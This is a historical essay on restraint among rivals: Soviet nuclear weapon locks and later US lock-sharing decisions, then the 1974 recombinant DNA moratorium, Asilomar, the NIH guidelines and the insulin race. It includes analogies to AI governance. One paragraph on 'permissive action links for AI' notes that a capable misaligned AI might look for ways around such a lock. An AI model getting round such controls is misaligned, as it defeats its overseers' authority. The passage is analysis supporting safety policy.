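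The order in which Soviet engineers installed the locks fits this explanation better than it fits imitation. They began with the long-range missiles, which had just lost the protection of separate storage, and did not lock the tactical weapons until years later. The Americans had started with their weapons in Europe because they feared losing control of them there. If the Soviet engineers had simply copied the Americans, or had thought only about Cuba, they would probably have begun with the tactical weapons stationed abroad.

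Soviet precautions eventually went beyond the American ones. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that all Soviet long-range weapons, including those at sea, had locks that needed codes from the leadership. The American navy had long relied instead on procedures that involved much of a submarine's crew. Unlike American missiles, Soviet missiles also carried explosive charges that could destroy them after a mistaken launch. These extra measures suggest that the Soviet government was not only trying to match American practice.

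The disclosures may still have helped. A Soviet engineer who wanted locks could point out that the Americans had them, and knowing that a device exists can save a designer from pursuing worse ideas. But Kramer warns that the most important documents are in Moscow, where the archives are hard to use, and Podvig calls the Soviet record fragmentary. On the present evidence, the United States may have given the Soviet Union the idea or encouraged people who already had it. That evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that the Soviet Union would have left its silo missiles unlocked without American advice.

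The worry about higher alert proved partly correct, since the locks came into use as the Soviet Union was making its missiles readier to fire. But most of that change came from better missiles, which the Soviet Union would have built even without an American speech about locks. The new command system also let Soviet leaders wait for confirmation of an attack, which made a war by mistake less likely.

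The attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 exposed a limit of all coded locks, which cannot stop people who hold the codes but have no right to them. According to Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command quoted in the Los Angeles Times, three senior commanders agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. Blair found it unsettling that so much had depended on individual officers' opposition.

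### Why simple locks are easier to share

Ding argues that whether such sharing works depends on how complex the technology is. One country can convey the idea of a simple lock to another in a speech. A complex lock also requires tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. Engineers have to learn how the lock behaves inside a real weapon, how to test it and what tends to go wrong, which requires long contact with people who have done it before.

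Such contact requires trust on both sides. The country offering help fears revealing how its own weapons work. The recipient has to let foreigners near its most secret technology, and it may fear a hidden backdoor that would let the supplier disable the weapons in a war. The supplier could try to prove that the lock has no backdoor by showing the recipient exactly how it works, but that would give away the secrets it wanted to protect. Neither side faces this problem if the recipient builds the lock itself from a general description.

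Arranged by complexity and trust, the four cases look like this.

| | Little trust | Trust built through joint work |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple lock** | Sharing can work: Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Sharing should be easy: none of the four cases |
| **Complex lock or method** | Sharing fails: China, 1990–1999; Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Sharing can work: Russia, 1994–2007 |

China asked for American help with its locks in the 1990s, and the United States refused. PALs had become much more sophisticated by then, and American officials feared that explaining them would tell China too much about the design of American warheads. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the warhead design laboratory at Los Alamos for much of that time, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn from a pre-eminent United States (*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, 2026). That eagerness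 made cooperation attractive to China, but it also made American officials nervous about what China might learn.

American and Chinese weapons scientists began working together in 1994 on subjects including protecting nuclear material and verifying arms control agreements. The exchange ended in 1999, amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American warhead designs. About five years was too short to build the trust that Ding thinks a complex lock requires. By then, anyone in Washington who proposed helping China with its warheads would have suffered serious political damage.

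Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize one, so the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its nuclear sites, but it withheld the complex locks. Pakistani officers also suspected that an American device might contain a secret switch for turning their weapons off. Agnew, who had told the sentry to shoot the bomb, thought the secrecy was a mistake, and in 2007 he told The New York Times that the United States should share the technology with any country that acquired nuclear weapons.

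After the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites, and their scientists soon ran basic physics experiments together. A 1994 agreement allowed the two sides to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. They agreed in advance on what they could discuss, and mostly shared procedures and general techniques, leaving out the details of particular weapons. Over the following years, they were able to share more complex methods than the Americans would discuss with China or Pakistan.

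### Other explanations for the four cases

The most obvious alternative explanation is strategic interest, meaning that a state shares a lock when it would benefit from its rival having one. This explains reasonably well both the offer to the Soviet Union and the help for Russia, whose weapons and nuclear material seemed poorly guarded in the 1990s. But it explains the Pakistani case poorly. Few American officials in late 2001 can have doubted that they would be safer if every Pakistani weapon had a good lock, yet the United States still withheld the complex locks.

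Law is a better explanation in Pakistan's case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states and forbids them to help any other country make nuclear weapons. Pakistan is not one of the five, so American lawyers could object that a lock built into a Pakistani warhead would break the treaty. They could not have raised that objection about China, which is one of the five.

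Relative advantage may explain more. McDonnell studied three attempts at nuclear cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union and concluded that rivals cooperate more readily when neither expects the other to gain a relative advantage. Russian designers already had advanced weapons and locks, so they had comparatively little to learn from an American explanation, while China and Pakistan had much more. A policy of never explaining complex locks to a less advanced country would have produced the same three decisions, regardless of how much the countries trusted each other.

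Four cases cannot separate these explanations, particularly since the only simple lock dates from the 1960s and all the complex ones from after 1990. Joint work in Russia may also have resulted from trust as much as it created it, because the two governments had just stopped being enemies. The scientists there mostly avoided the details of particular weapons, so what they shared may have been easier to share than the locks China wanted. Ding's claim about simple technology seems the most secure part of his theory, since a recipient who can do the work alone needs little trust. His claim that working together can make up for complexity rests largely on the Russian case.

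### A remedy that left the rival armed

Szilard had asked Joliot to give up publication, and the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb wanted their government to give up a weapon. McNaughton asked for much less, because the Soviet Union could fit locks to its weapons and keep them all, under firmer control than before.

This made it less important whether Moscow believed the warning. The hypothetical rival that expected to lose 14 by carrying on would not give up 30 to pause, but it would give up 5 for a lock that removed the danger. The Soviet Union's decision to fit locks is therefore poor evidence that the Americans had persuaded it of anything.

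Nobody needed to check whether the other side had installed locks, because a government that secretly left its own weapons unlocked would mostly have endangered itself. With a halt in nuclear testing, by contrast, each side could gain by testing while the other held back. When the Soviet Union proposed such a halt in March 1958, both sides rushed to finish their tests before it took effect, and they argued for years about how to detect a secret explosion. The halt collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The main military objection to locks was that they might delay a launch in wartime, a risk that commanders on both sides could reduce with better communications.

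The precedent has led to calls for a "permissive action link for AI". The phrase can mean a technical control, such as a code from someone in authority that an AI system needs before it can run or take certain actions, or a policy of helping rivals make their AI safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example in the second sense, and suggests that keeping a competitor safer may again be in the United States' own interest. It adds that technical help could also advance Chinese AI, so the two countries might do better to begin with subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

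Ding's argument about complexity supports that caution. A procedure for reporting incidents resembles the simple lock of 1962, because one country can describe it and another can set up its own version. A safety method that depends on how a company trains its best models is closer to the locks that the United States would not explain to China. RAND also argues that experts need to build relationships before their governments need them, and in the nuclear field many of those relationships have lapsed. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but the American nuclear-risk non-profit NTI (2026) reports that competition has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from both countries still met there unofficially in July 2026.

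The PAL is also limited as a technical model because it protects against unauthorized users, and the weapon it locks has no aims of its own. A misaligned AI system could do harm even when all its users were authorized, and a capable one might look for ways around the lock. A code would help against theft and misuse, but developers would still have to find out what the system would do once unlocked.

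## The recombinant DNA moratorium among competing laboratories, 1973–1976

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked laboratories throughout the world, including their competitors, to put off some promising experiments because the results might be dangerous. This was more than the United States had asked of Moscow over weapon locks. The biologists' request led to a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of work, and its organisers later said that everyone had kept to it.

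In a recombinant DNA experiment, a biologist would use an enzyme to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome. A bacterium that took up the plasmid would then copy the foreign DNA as it multiplied. Biologists usually worked with *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) because they knew it better than any other organism. But strains of *E. coli* also live in the human intestine, where they can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

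Biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. One such virus, the monkey virus SV40, causes tumours in hamsters. They also worried that putting a gene for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked it might create an infection that doctors could not treat. No laboratory was known to have caused either harm, and some of the evidence about SV40 was reassuring. Contaminated polio vaccine had exposed several million people to the virus in the 1950s, and by 1973 there was no sign of a change in their cancer rates. But nobody knew whether SV40 genes would be as harmless inside a bacterium that kept copying them.

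### Berg gives up an experiment

Stanford biochemist Paul Berg wanted to use SV40 to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells and see whether the genes worked there. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned the reverse, growing SV40 genes in *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described her plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a research centre on Long Island, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg told him to get lost.

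Berg then talked to friends and colleagues, including virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. He could not convince himself that there was no risk, and he doubted he had the right to accept it for the people who worked around him. By the end of 1971 he had postponed the experiment. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, adds that one of Berg's main co-workers left for Michigan a few months later, which made the postponement indefinite.

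Berg's laboratory missed a major discovery because of the decision. In 1972 Mertz found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves cut DNA with sticky ends that join easily. This reduced the number of enzymes she needed from six to two, and she later said a bright high school student might have managed the new method. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that someone at a meeting that August asked Mertz whether she had put her SV40 hybrids into *E. coli*. She answered that she had destroyed them in a steriliser because of the possible hazard.

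Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, avoided tumour viruses and joined two bacterial plasmids. By March 1973 they had grown the joined DNA in *E. coli*, the step that Mertz had not taken. Berg had stopped to protect the people around him, not to persuade his competitors, but when he asked them to stop in 1974, they knew that he had already given up an experiment of his own.

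He also had some evidence that laboratory organisms were reaching people. In January 1973 he gathered about 100 scientists at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss tumour viruses, and they found no proof that any known virus caused human cancer. Afterwards he had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them tested positive, which meant the virus had already infected them. None was ill, but many biochemists still sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth and had little training in handling germs.

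### From a conference vote to a published request

Boyer presented his work with Cohen in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. One excited listener pointed out that biologists could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem and to publish their request. The resulting letter, published in *Science* that September, contained a warning that some hybrid molecules might harm laboratory workers and the public, and a request for a study committee, but did not mention a halt.

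The academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile, other scientists had begun writing to Cohen for his plasmid, the only one then known to work for these experiments. Some wanted to do exactly what Berg had given up two years before, and he told Time that he was "really shocked". When he asked callers about the danger of their plans, he found that they had not really thought about it.

On 17 April 1974 Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. As Berg remembered it, Zinder said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. The group agreed on a public letter. Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, whose experiments had caused much of the concern, also signed it. The academy's Assembly of Life Sciences endorsed the letter, which gave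 the eleven American signers institutional backing.

The signatories announced the letter at a press conference on 18 July, and *Science* published it on 26 July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), soon known as the Berg letter. The signatories sorted the experiments as follows.

| Experiment | Request |
|---|---|
| Type 1: making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they lacked, or that combined resistance to useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature | Defer |
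| Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA | Defer |
| Joining DNA from animal cells to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh carefully |

They also asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that the risks were "potential rather than demonstrated" and that worthwhile experiments would have to be postponed, perhaps permanently. The word "moratorium" does not appear in the letter. Matthew Cobb, a zoologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, told the Science History Institute that the term came from the debates over atomic weapons.

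In 1973 Boyer, Cohen and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had put frog genes into *E. coli*. Hogness and Davis had done similar work with fruit fly DNA. These experiments opened up the study of animal genes. The letter asked scientists to weigh such experiments carefully but not to defer them, so four of its eleven signatories (Boyer, Cohen, Hogness and Davis) could continue working in a large and exciting part of their own field.

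### Whether everyone complied

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* repeats the phrase. Neither account offers any evidence for it, and Berg and Singer had helped to organise the moratorium whose success they were describing. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a biologist could have tried a Type 1 experiment and then sterilised the cultures, leaving nothing for an outsider to find.

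That biologist would also have gained very little, because academic scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, and publishing would have exposed the breach. Szilard had wanted to keep results out of the journals in 1939, but in 1974 the journals were the nearest thing to verification. This check only worked on people who wanted to publish, since a company or a weapons programme could profit from results it never announced.

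Colleagues might also have found out in other ways. Researchers usually needed Cohen's plasmid and often got the enzyme EcoRI from Boyer's laboratory, so Cohen and Boyer, both signatories, had a fair idea of who was planning which experiments. Cobb thinks the organisers could call for a halt because the field was small and they knew everybody in it.

The clearest evidence that someone stopped work comes from Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama. About a month after the letter appeared, he sent its signatories a 16-page memorandum, with hundreds of copies for other biologists. Fredrickson quotes his pledge to end his ongoing Type 1 experiments and not to begin any of Type 2. Curtiss also thought the restrictions should be tighter. Although his pledge cannot show that every laboratory complied, it does show that the letter interrupted work in progress at a laboratory outside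 the original group.

British scientists treated the pause as time to write rules. The Advisory Board for the Research Councils, which advised the government on research funding, set up a working party under the botanist Lord Ashby. In November 1974, Ashby told Berg that its members agreed the pause had been valuable because it had made researchers assess the situation (Ashby, 1974). They saw two ways to reduce the hazard: containing the bacteria as hospitals and laboratories contained dangerous germs, and "disarming the bug" with mutations that would stop it living in people. The working party published its report in January 1975. The education secretary later told Parliament that the group had concluded the work should continue under rigorous safeguards because of its great benefits (Hansard, 1975).

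The report attracted little attention outside science. In *Tailored genes*, Dixon (1975) was surprised by the muted press coverage and thought the report would have made banner headlines a couple of years earlier. A second working party drew up a code of practice that matched the level of precaution to the potential hazard (Hansard, 1976). These documents show official support for caution in Britain, but not how many British laboratories had stopped an experiment. EMBO, the European organisation for molecular biology, recalls that members of its council feared unjustified alarm would lead to restrictive regulations.

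The most outspoken British critic was Ephraim Anderson, a bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection. *Nature* had accidentally dropped a word from its version of the letter, which made the request look like a ban on research he had done for years. He complained that the Americans could have presented their statement "less pompously". His better objection was scientific, as he and a colleague had evidence that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other bacteria in the gut. Other scientists saw any limit as an attack on academic freedom, while some wanted a complete ban.

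The laboratories had to observe the halt for only a little over seven months, from the press conference in July to the end of the international meeting in February. The letter had announced that meeting from the start. In the meantime, a laboratory that had planned to use SV40 could work on fruit flies instead.

### The decision at Asilomar, February 1975

The meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Berg chose the guests, about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists also attended, having agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The biologist Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, became its most forceful speaker. He had accepted Berg's invitation in a 1974 letter from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, while preparing his evidence for Ashby.

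Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with no hazard at all, then led a session on weakening the bacteria themselves. Locked doors and filtered air can keep organisms in a laboratory, but a careless worker can still carry them out, and that mistake matters less if the bacteria cannot live outside. The idea also appealed to people who wanted to get back to work, because they could build such bacteria with methods they already understood. That night, specialists in lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, stayed up late designing a safer version of it for carrying foreign DNA.

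Agreement on the details was much harder. A panel on plasmids proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that its recommendations might become law. Watson had signed the letter seven months earlier, but he now wanted the moratorium to end without such categories. Singer immediately asked him what had changed.

The panel on viruses at Asilomar thought that existing precautions for tumour viruses were enough for most of the work. Only Andrew Lewis of the NIH dissented. He wanted researchers to wait for safer carriers before recombining animal virus DNA. Lewis had already seen how a competitor could react to a warning. In 1971 Watson, the new director of Cold Spring Harbor, had demanded samples of some unusual hybrid viruses that Lewis had found and listed ways to force him to hand them over. Lewis wanted anyone who received them to acknowledge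 the possible danger first. A day after Lewis dissented at Asilomar, the panel issued a new report that recommended both secure laboratories and weakened organisms when putting viral DNA into bacteria.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists what might happen if someone got hurt. A technician might sue the head of the laboratory, and the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the experiments. Fredrickson thinks this made the participants more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers spent the night writing a statement for them to vote on.

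The final morning was disorderly. Brenner suggested testing opinion on the proposition that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority agreed. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, and only four or five people opposed it. They included Lederberg and two of the eleven people who had called for the moratorium, Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he could not support something without seeing its wording.

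*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the final version by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), rests on the principle that the more dangerous an experiment seems, the better its containment should be. Experimenters could use ordinary precautions when recombining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes naturally. Most work with DNA from frogs, fish and insects called for slightly stricter conditions and the safest carrier available. Unidentified fragments of DNA from mammals or birds might contain hidden viruses, so they required a moderate-risk laboratory and a host that could barely grow outside it.

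The statement also left some experiments on hold. Researchers were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous germs or DNA that contained toxin genes, or to grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The end of the pause made some work harder. Under the Berg letter, researchers could clone mouse DNA in ordinary *E. coli* if they first considered the experiment carefully. After Asilomar, they needed a laboratory with stricter containment and usually a weakened bacterium that was still being developed.

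### The 1976 guidelines as a condition of funding

The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. It then spent most of the year writing a permanent version. Critics attacked an early draft from both sides, though most called it too lax. In December the committee voted line by line on three competing texts. The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. Fredrickson, who published a history of Asilomar in 1991, was NIH director by then.

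The guidelines gave each permitted experiment two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. The laboratory ratings ran from P1 to P4 and corresponded roughly to the four levels from Asilomar.

| Asilomar, 1975 | NIH, 1976 | Main precautions in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes, including no eating or smoking |
| Low risk | P2 | No mouth pipetting, limited access, care to avoid airborne droplets |
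| Moderate risk | P3 | Air pressure kept below that outside, safety cabinets, gloves |
| High risk | P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

The ratings for organisms ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard K-12 strain, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain until only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required them to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. A single *E. coli* cell can multiply into 100 billion in a day, so if an EK2 culture of that size escaped, about 1,000 bacteria might survive. This was one reason to use both kinds of protection.

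According to the National Library of Medicine, the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold support from anyone who ignored the guidelines. A laboratory that ignored the moratorium in 1974 risked its colleagues' disapproval, but by 1976 a laboratory that broke the guidelines risked losing its grant. This threat did not apply to companies that took no NIH money, and Congress never passed any of the laws its members proposed.

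The restrictions lasted much longer than the moratorium. The NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, after scientists at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth had concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Anderson had presented similar evidence at Asilomar, but participants had little time to consider it.

### Why competing laboratories held back

The case has come up again in the debate over slowing down AI. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, describes the AI race as a collective action problem. The biologists had a milder version. They competed hard for discoveries, but they lost little by waiting, and a competitor who broke the agreement could hardly benefit without telling everyone.

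The laboratories held back in 1974 without strong evidence of danger. They all knew the methods, so their scientists could follow the argument about *E. coli* and see that it had gaps on both sides. Berg and Singer report that scientists did millions of recombinant DNA experiments over the next twenty years without any documented hazard to public health. In their view, the people who had said there was no risk were right.

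The letter also gave rivals little new technical information, unlike a public warning about the hydrogen bomb. By July 1974 biologists already knew that recombinant DNA worked, and some were asking Cohen for the plasmid.

The signatories' position in the race probably helped more. Berg had already lost ground by stopping three years before the letter, and Cohen, who studied antibiotic resistance, was accepting limits on his own subject. A suspicious rival could still have seen the pause as self-serving, since Cohen and Boyer had already done the first cloning experiments and a halt might have protected their lead. Stanford also applied for a patent on the method in November 1974, while the pause was still in force. But the letter was more convincing because it restricted its signatories as well as the laboratories behind them.

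The small number of laboratories made agreement easier, although this advantage was disappearing. In 1971 Berg's group was one of very few that could have made SV40 hybrids, so its decision not to was enough to remove most of the immediate danger. After Mertz's discovery many more people could make them, so Berg needed a public letter. Luckily for him, these researchers still depended on materials from a few sources.

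Funders could have punished a breach, but the NIH had no rules of its own for recombinant DNA when the moratorium began. Its influence in 1974 was mainly indirect, since scientists who depended on its grants had good reason not to look reckless. They also worried about outside regulation. If a laboratory had broken the moratorium and caused an accident, it might have brought on the laws that Lederberg feared for every laboratory, so even scientists who doubted the danger had a reason to wait.

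Scientists probably kept to the moratorium mainly because they lost little by waiting, although not everyone thought the loss was small. At the January 1973 meeting Francis Black, a Yale virologist, argued that safety precautions would use up grants and slow down cancer research. Even if five or ten people died, he said, the lives saved might far outweigh those deaths. Few scientists would have put it so bluntly, but a halt of several years would have given many more of them a reason to agree with him. The moratorium ended too soon to show how long they would have kept to it.

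### Who was missing from the meeting

Some critics objected more to who made the decision at Asilomar than to the decision itself. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent the participants an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate their own work wisely without the public. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a way to take part, and compared the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarette production. The participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter.

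Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who belonged to the group, was not on Berg's original list. Pollack turned down his own place and suggested Beckwith, who also declined, because he did not want to be the only person there in favour of stopping the work altogether. The lawyers who spoke at the meeting were friendlier to the scientists, but several made a similar point, that the public was paying for the research and would insist on having a say.

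The organisers also kept the agenda narrow, limiting it mostly to laboratory safety. Biologists had been discussing the social effects of genetic engineering since at least 1969, including whether governments or doctors might use it for eugenics, and some people at the Gordon Conference had raised biological warfare. Berg and Singer say they left out ethics on purpose, partly because time was short and partly because genetic engineering of people still seemed remote. Yi notes that historians have criticised this approach as technocratic, meaning that it turned a question about what society should allow into one that only experts could answer.

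The critics were right that the organisers had chosen a question and a group that suited them, but that choice also made an agreement possible. The participants barely managed to agree on rules for pipettes and air pressure in three and a half days, and they would have had little chance of settling the future of human genetics. Over the next few years, people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ann Arbor, Michigan, still fought publicly over whether to allow the research in their towns, and opponents went to court to stop it elsewhere.

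The narrow agenda also shaped the rules from Asilomar, which were meant for scientists who wanted to avoid accidents and publish their results. The rules offered much less protection against people who wanted to sell what the bacteria made or use the bacteria as weapons.

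## Where the recombinant DNA restraint failed: the insulin race and Soviet weapons

By the time biologists met at Asilomar in February 1975, Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic method of recombining DNA, and the Soviet government had approved a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetics.

### Stanford's patent application

In May 1974 The New York Times reported that Morrow, Cohen and Boyer had copied frog genes in bacteria, and suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who licensed inventions for Stanford, read the article and approached the scientists. Yi recounts that Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated too, until Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave the profits from basic research to private industry. Cohen sent Stanford a formal description of the invention on 24 June. The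 next month he and Boyer signed the Berg letter, and in November Stanford filed a patent application.

Stanford's lawyer asked the co-authors of Cohen and Boyer's papers to sign away any claim to be inventors. Morrow refused, and so did Robert Helling, who had worked on the first plasmid experiments. Morrow asked how anyone could patent methods that NIH grants had mostly paid for. Helling thought even the narrowest list of inventors would have to include himself, Morrow, Davis and Mertz.

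Morrow also wrote to Berg, who was preparing for Asilomar. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) says that Berg was horrified, and that if the news had spread, the biologists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quick. Two weeks before the meeting, Reimers told a Stanford administrator that the biochemists were worried about how other scientists would see a university that filed for a patent while advising them to "go slow". They discussed abandoning the application or giving it to an outside organisation. Stanford kept the application, and its lawyers said that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally. When Helling raised the subject at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it.

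The signatories probably did not ask for a halt to protect a patent. Berg's group decided to call for the halt in April 1974, a month before the article that gave Reimers the idea of a patent, and a halt did little for a patent on experiments that Cohen and Boyer had already published. But an outsider could not have known the order of events, and two signatories whose support for the halt had looked like a sacrifice now seemed to have something to gain.

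At a symposium at MIT in June 1976, Cohen told his critics that Stanford would require companies using the method to follow the NIH guidelines, which would have extended the rules to laboratories that the NIH did not fund. Reimers had privately claimed less in August 1974, when he told the NIH that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint. Stanford also had no patent to license until 1980, two years after the race for insulin had ended.

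### Three attempts to make human insulin

Diabetics depended on insulin from animals, which was expensive and hard to obtain. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* explains that the hormone suited the new methods because its genetic pattern is relatively simple. Three groups competed to make the human version in bacteria: Howard Goodman's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, and Genentech, the company Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded in April 1976.

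The guidelines allowed researchers to clone rat insulin genes only in plasmids that the NIH had certified. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in Goodman's laboratory, used a new plasmid called pBR322 from Boyer's laboratory. He thought the NIH had approved it and did not know it still needed certification. The team discovered the mistake on 4 February but, according to Yi, continued to work with the bacteria and showed that one culture contained insulin sequences. They eventually destroyed the cultures. The breach became known after a rumour led a reporter to telephone Boyer and led the university to investigate.

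Goodman's team then published the cloning of rat insulin in *Science*, using a plasmid that the NIH had certified. They had finished only three weeks after the certification, so some people suspected that the paper did not describe the experiment they had done. The team might also have been fast because of what they had learned from working with the forbidden bacteria, even if they destroyed the bacteria themselves. Janet Hopson, who spent 95 days observing Boyer's laboratory, wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

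The breach raised doubts about whether the university could patent its insulin clones, which may have worried the team more than the NIH did. A lot of money was at stake. Two decades later, the university was still fighting the drug company Eli Lilly over insulin patents in the Federal Circuit case *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997).

Experiments with human insulin genes required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, so Gilbert's group took its work to Porton Down, a British government centre for research on chemical and germ warfare. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed the trip to Britain's less stringent regulations, but the working conditions were still strict. Gilbert recalled in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that the group spent a month in a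 laboratory that could be completely sterilised if an alarm went off.

Gilbert's team had one chance to find the human insulin gene, but they ended up with the code for rat insulin. In the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert describes their plan to identify the human gene by seeing which piece of DNA stuck to a fragment of the rat insulin gene. Before they left America, a speck of dried rat DNA on a glass tube or gel plate had apparently mixed with their human material. Their test was badly suited to catching the mistake, because a rat fragment should stick to rat DNA at least as readily as to human DNA.

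Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, and he had seen breaches of the rules disrupt other projects. In February 1977 he contacted Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at the City of Hope hospital, who could build genes from chemicals. The rules for mammalian DNA were strict because it might carry a hidden virus. An artificial gene with a known sequence could not carry one, so those rules did not apply to it. Riggs later said the controversy had "actually influenced a change in the plan". The method worked for a smaller hormone in 1977 and for human insulin in August 1978. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported Genentech's announcement in September.

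Genentech avoided the guidelines by removing the hazard that justified them. This is a good outcome for a safety rule, and it was possible because the guidelines restricted a source of danger and left people free to make insulin more safely. The San Francisco breach is better evidence that competition weakened the biologists' restraint.

### Why companies followed the NIH guidelines

The San Francisco breach happened in a university laboratory that had to follow the guidelines. A company working with its own money could legally ignore them, as critics pointed out at a public hearing in 1976. The next year, protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum carried a sign that read "public debate before private profit".

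Companies nevertheless mostly followed the guidelines, as far as outsiders could tell. One reason was that the first biotechnology companies depended on universities. Genentech spent its early investment of $100,000 on insulin research in Boyer's laboratory, and his university could have lost its NIH grants. Fredrickson recalls that townships, states and Congress were all debating bills to control the research, so companies, like the academics before them, also had reason to fear stricter laws. Any company that hoped to sell insulin would also have to satisfy drug regulators.

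This evidence doesn't prove that every company complied, since the NIH could not inspect private laboratories. But a company that broke the rules would have risked losing its university partners and its future product to gain a few months' lead. That lead became even less valuable once the NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspection

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the biologist Matthew Meselson with persuading him some months later to give up military research on toxins too. The Americans destroyed their stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, with reporters watching, and converted the facilities to other uses.

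This was a more convincing signal than a speech, but a Soviet general could still discount it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that the Americans had decided the weapons "lacked military usefulness". Giving up a weapon proves less about a government's intentions if the government thinks the weapon is useless. Burning one stockpile in public also cannot rule out the existence of another.

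Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two countries removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar.

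According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union decided at the end of 1971 to expand its offensive programme massively, only months before it signed the convention. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Either way, it came well before the Berg letter of 1974, so the biologists' warning did not cause it.

### Why Soviet biologists wanted the programme

Soviet biology was then recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics until 1964. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up with the West and seems to have concluded that the military was the surest source of money. Zilinskas quotes a possibly apocryphal remark in which Ovchinnikov says the party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

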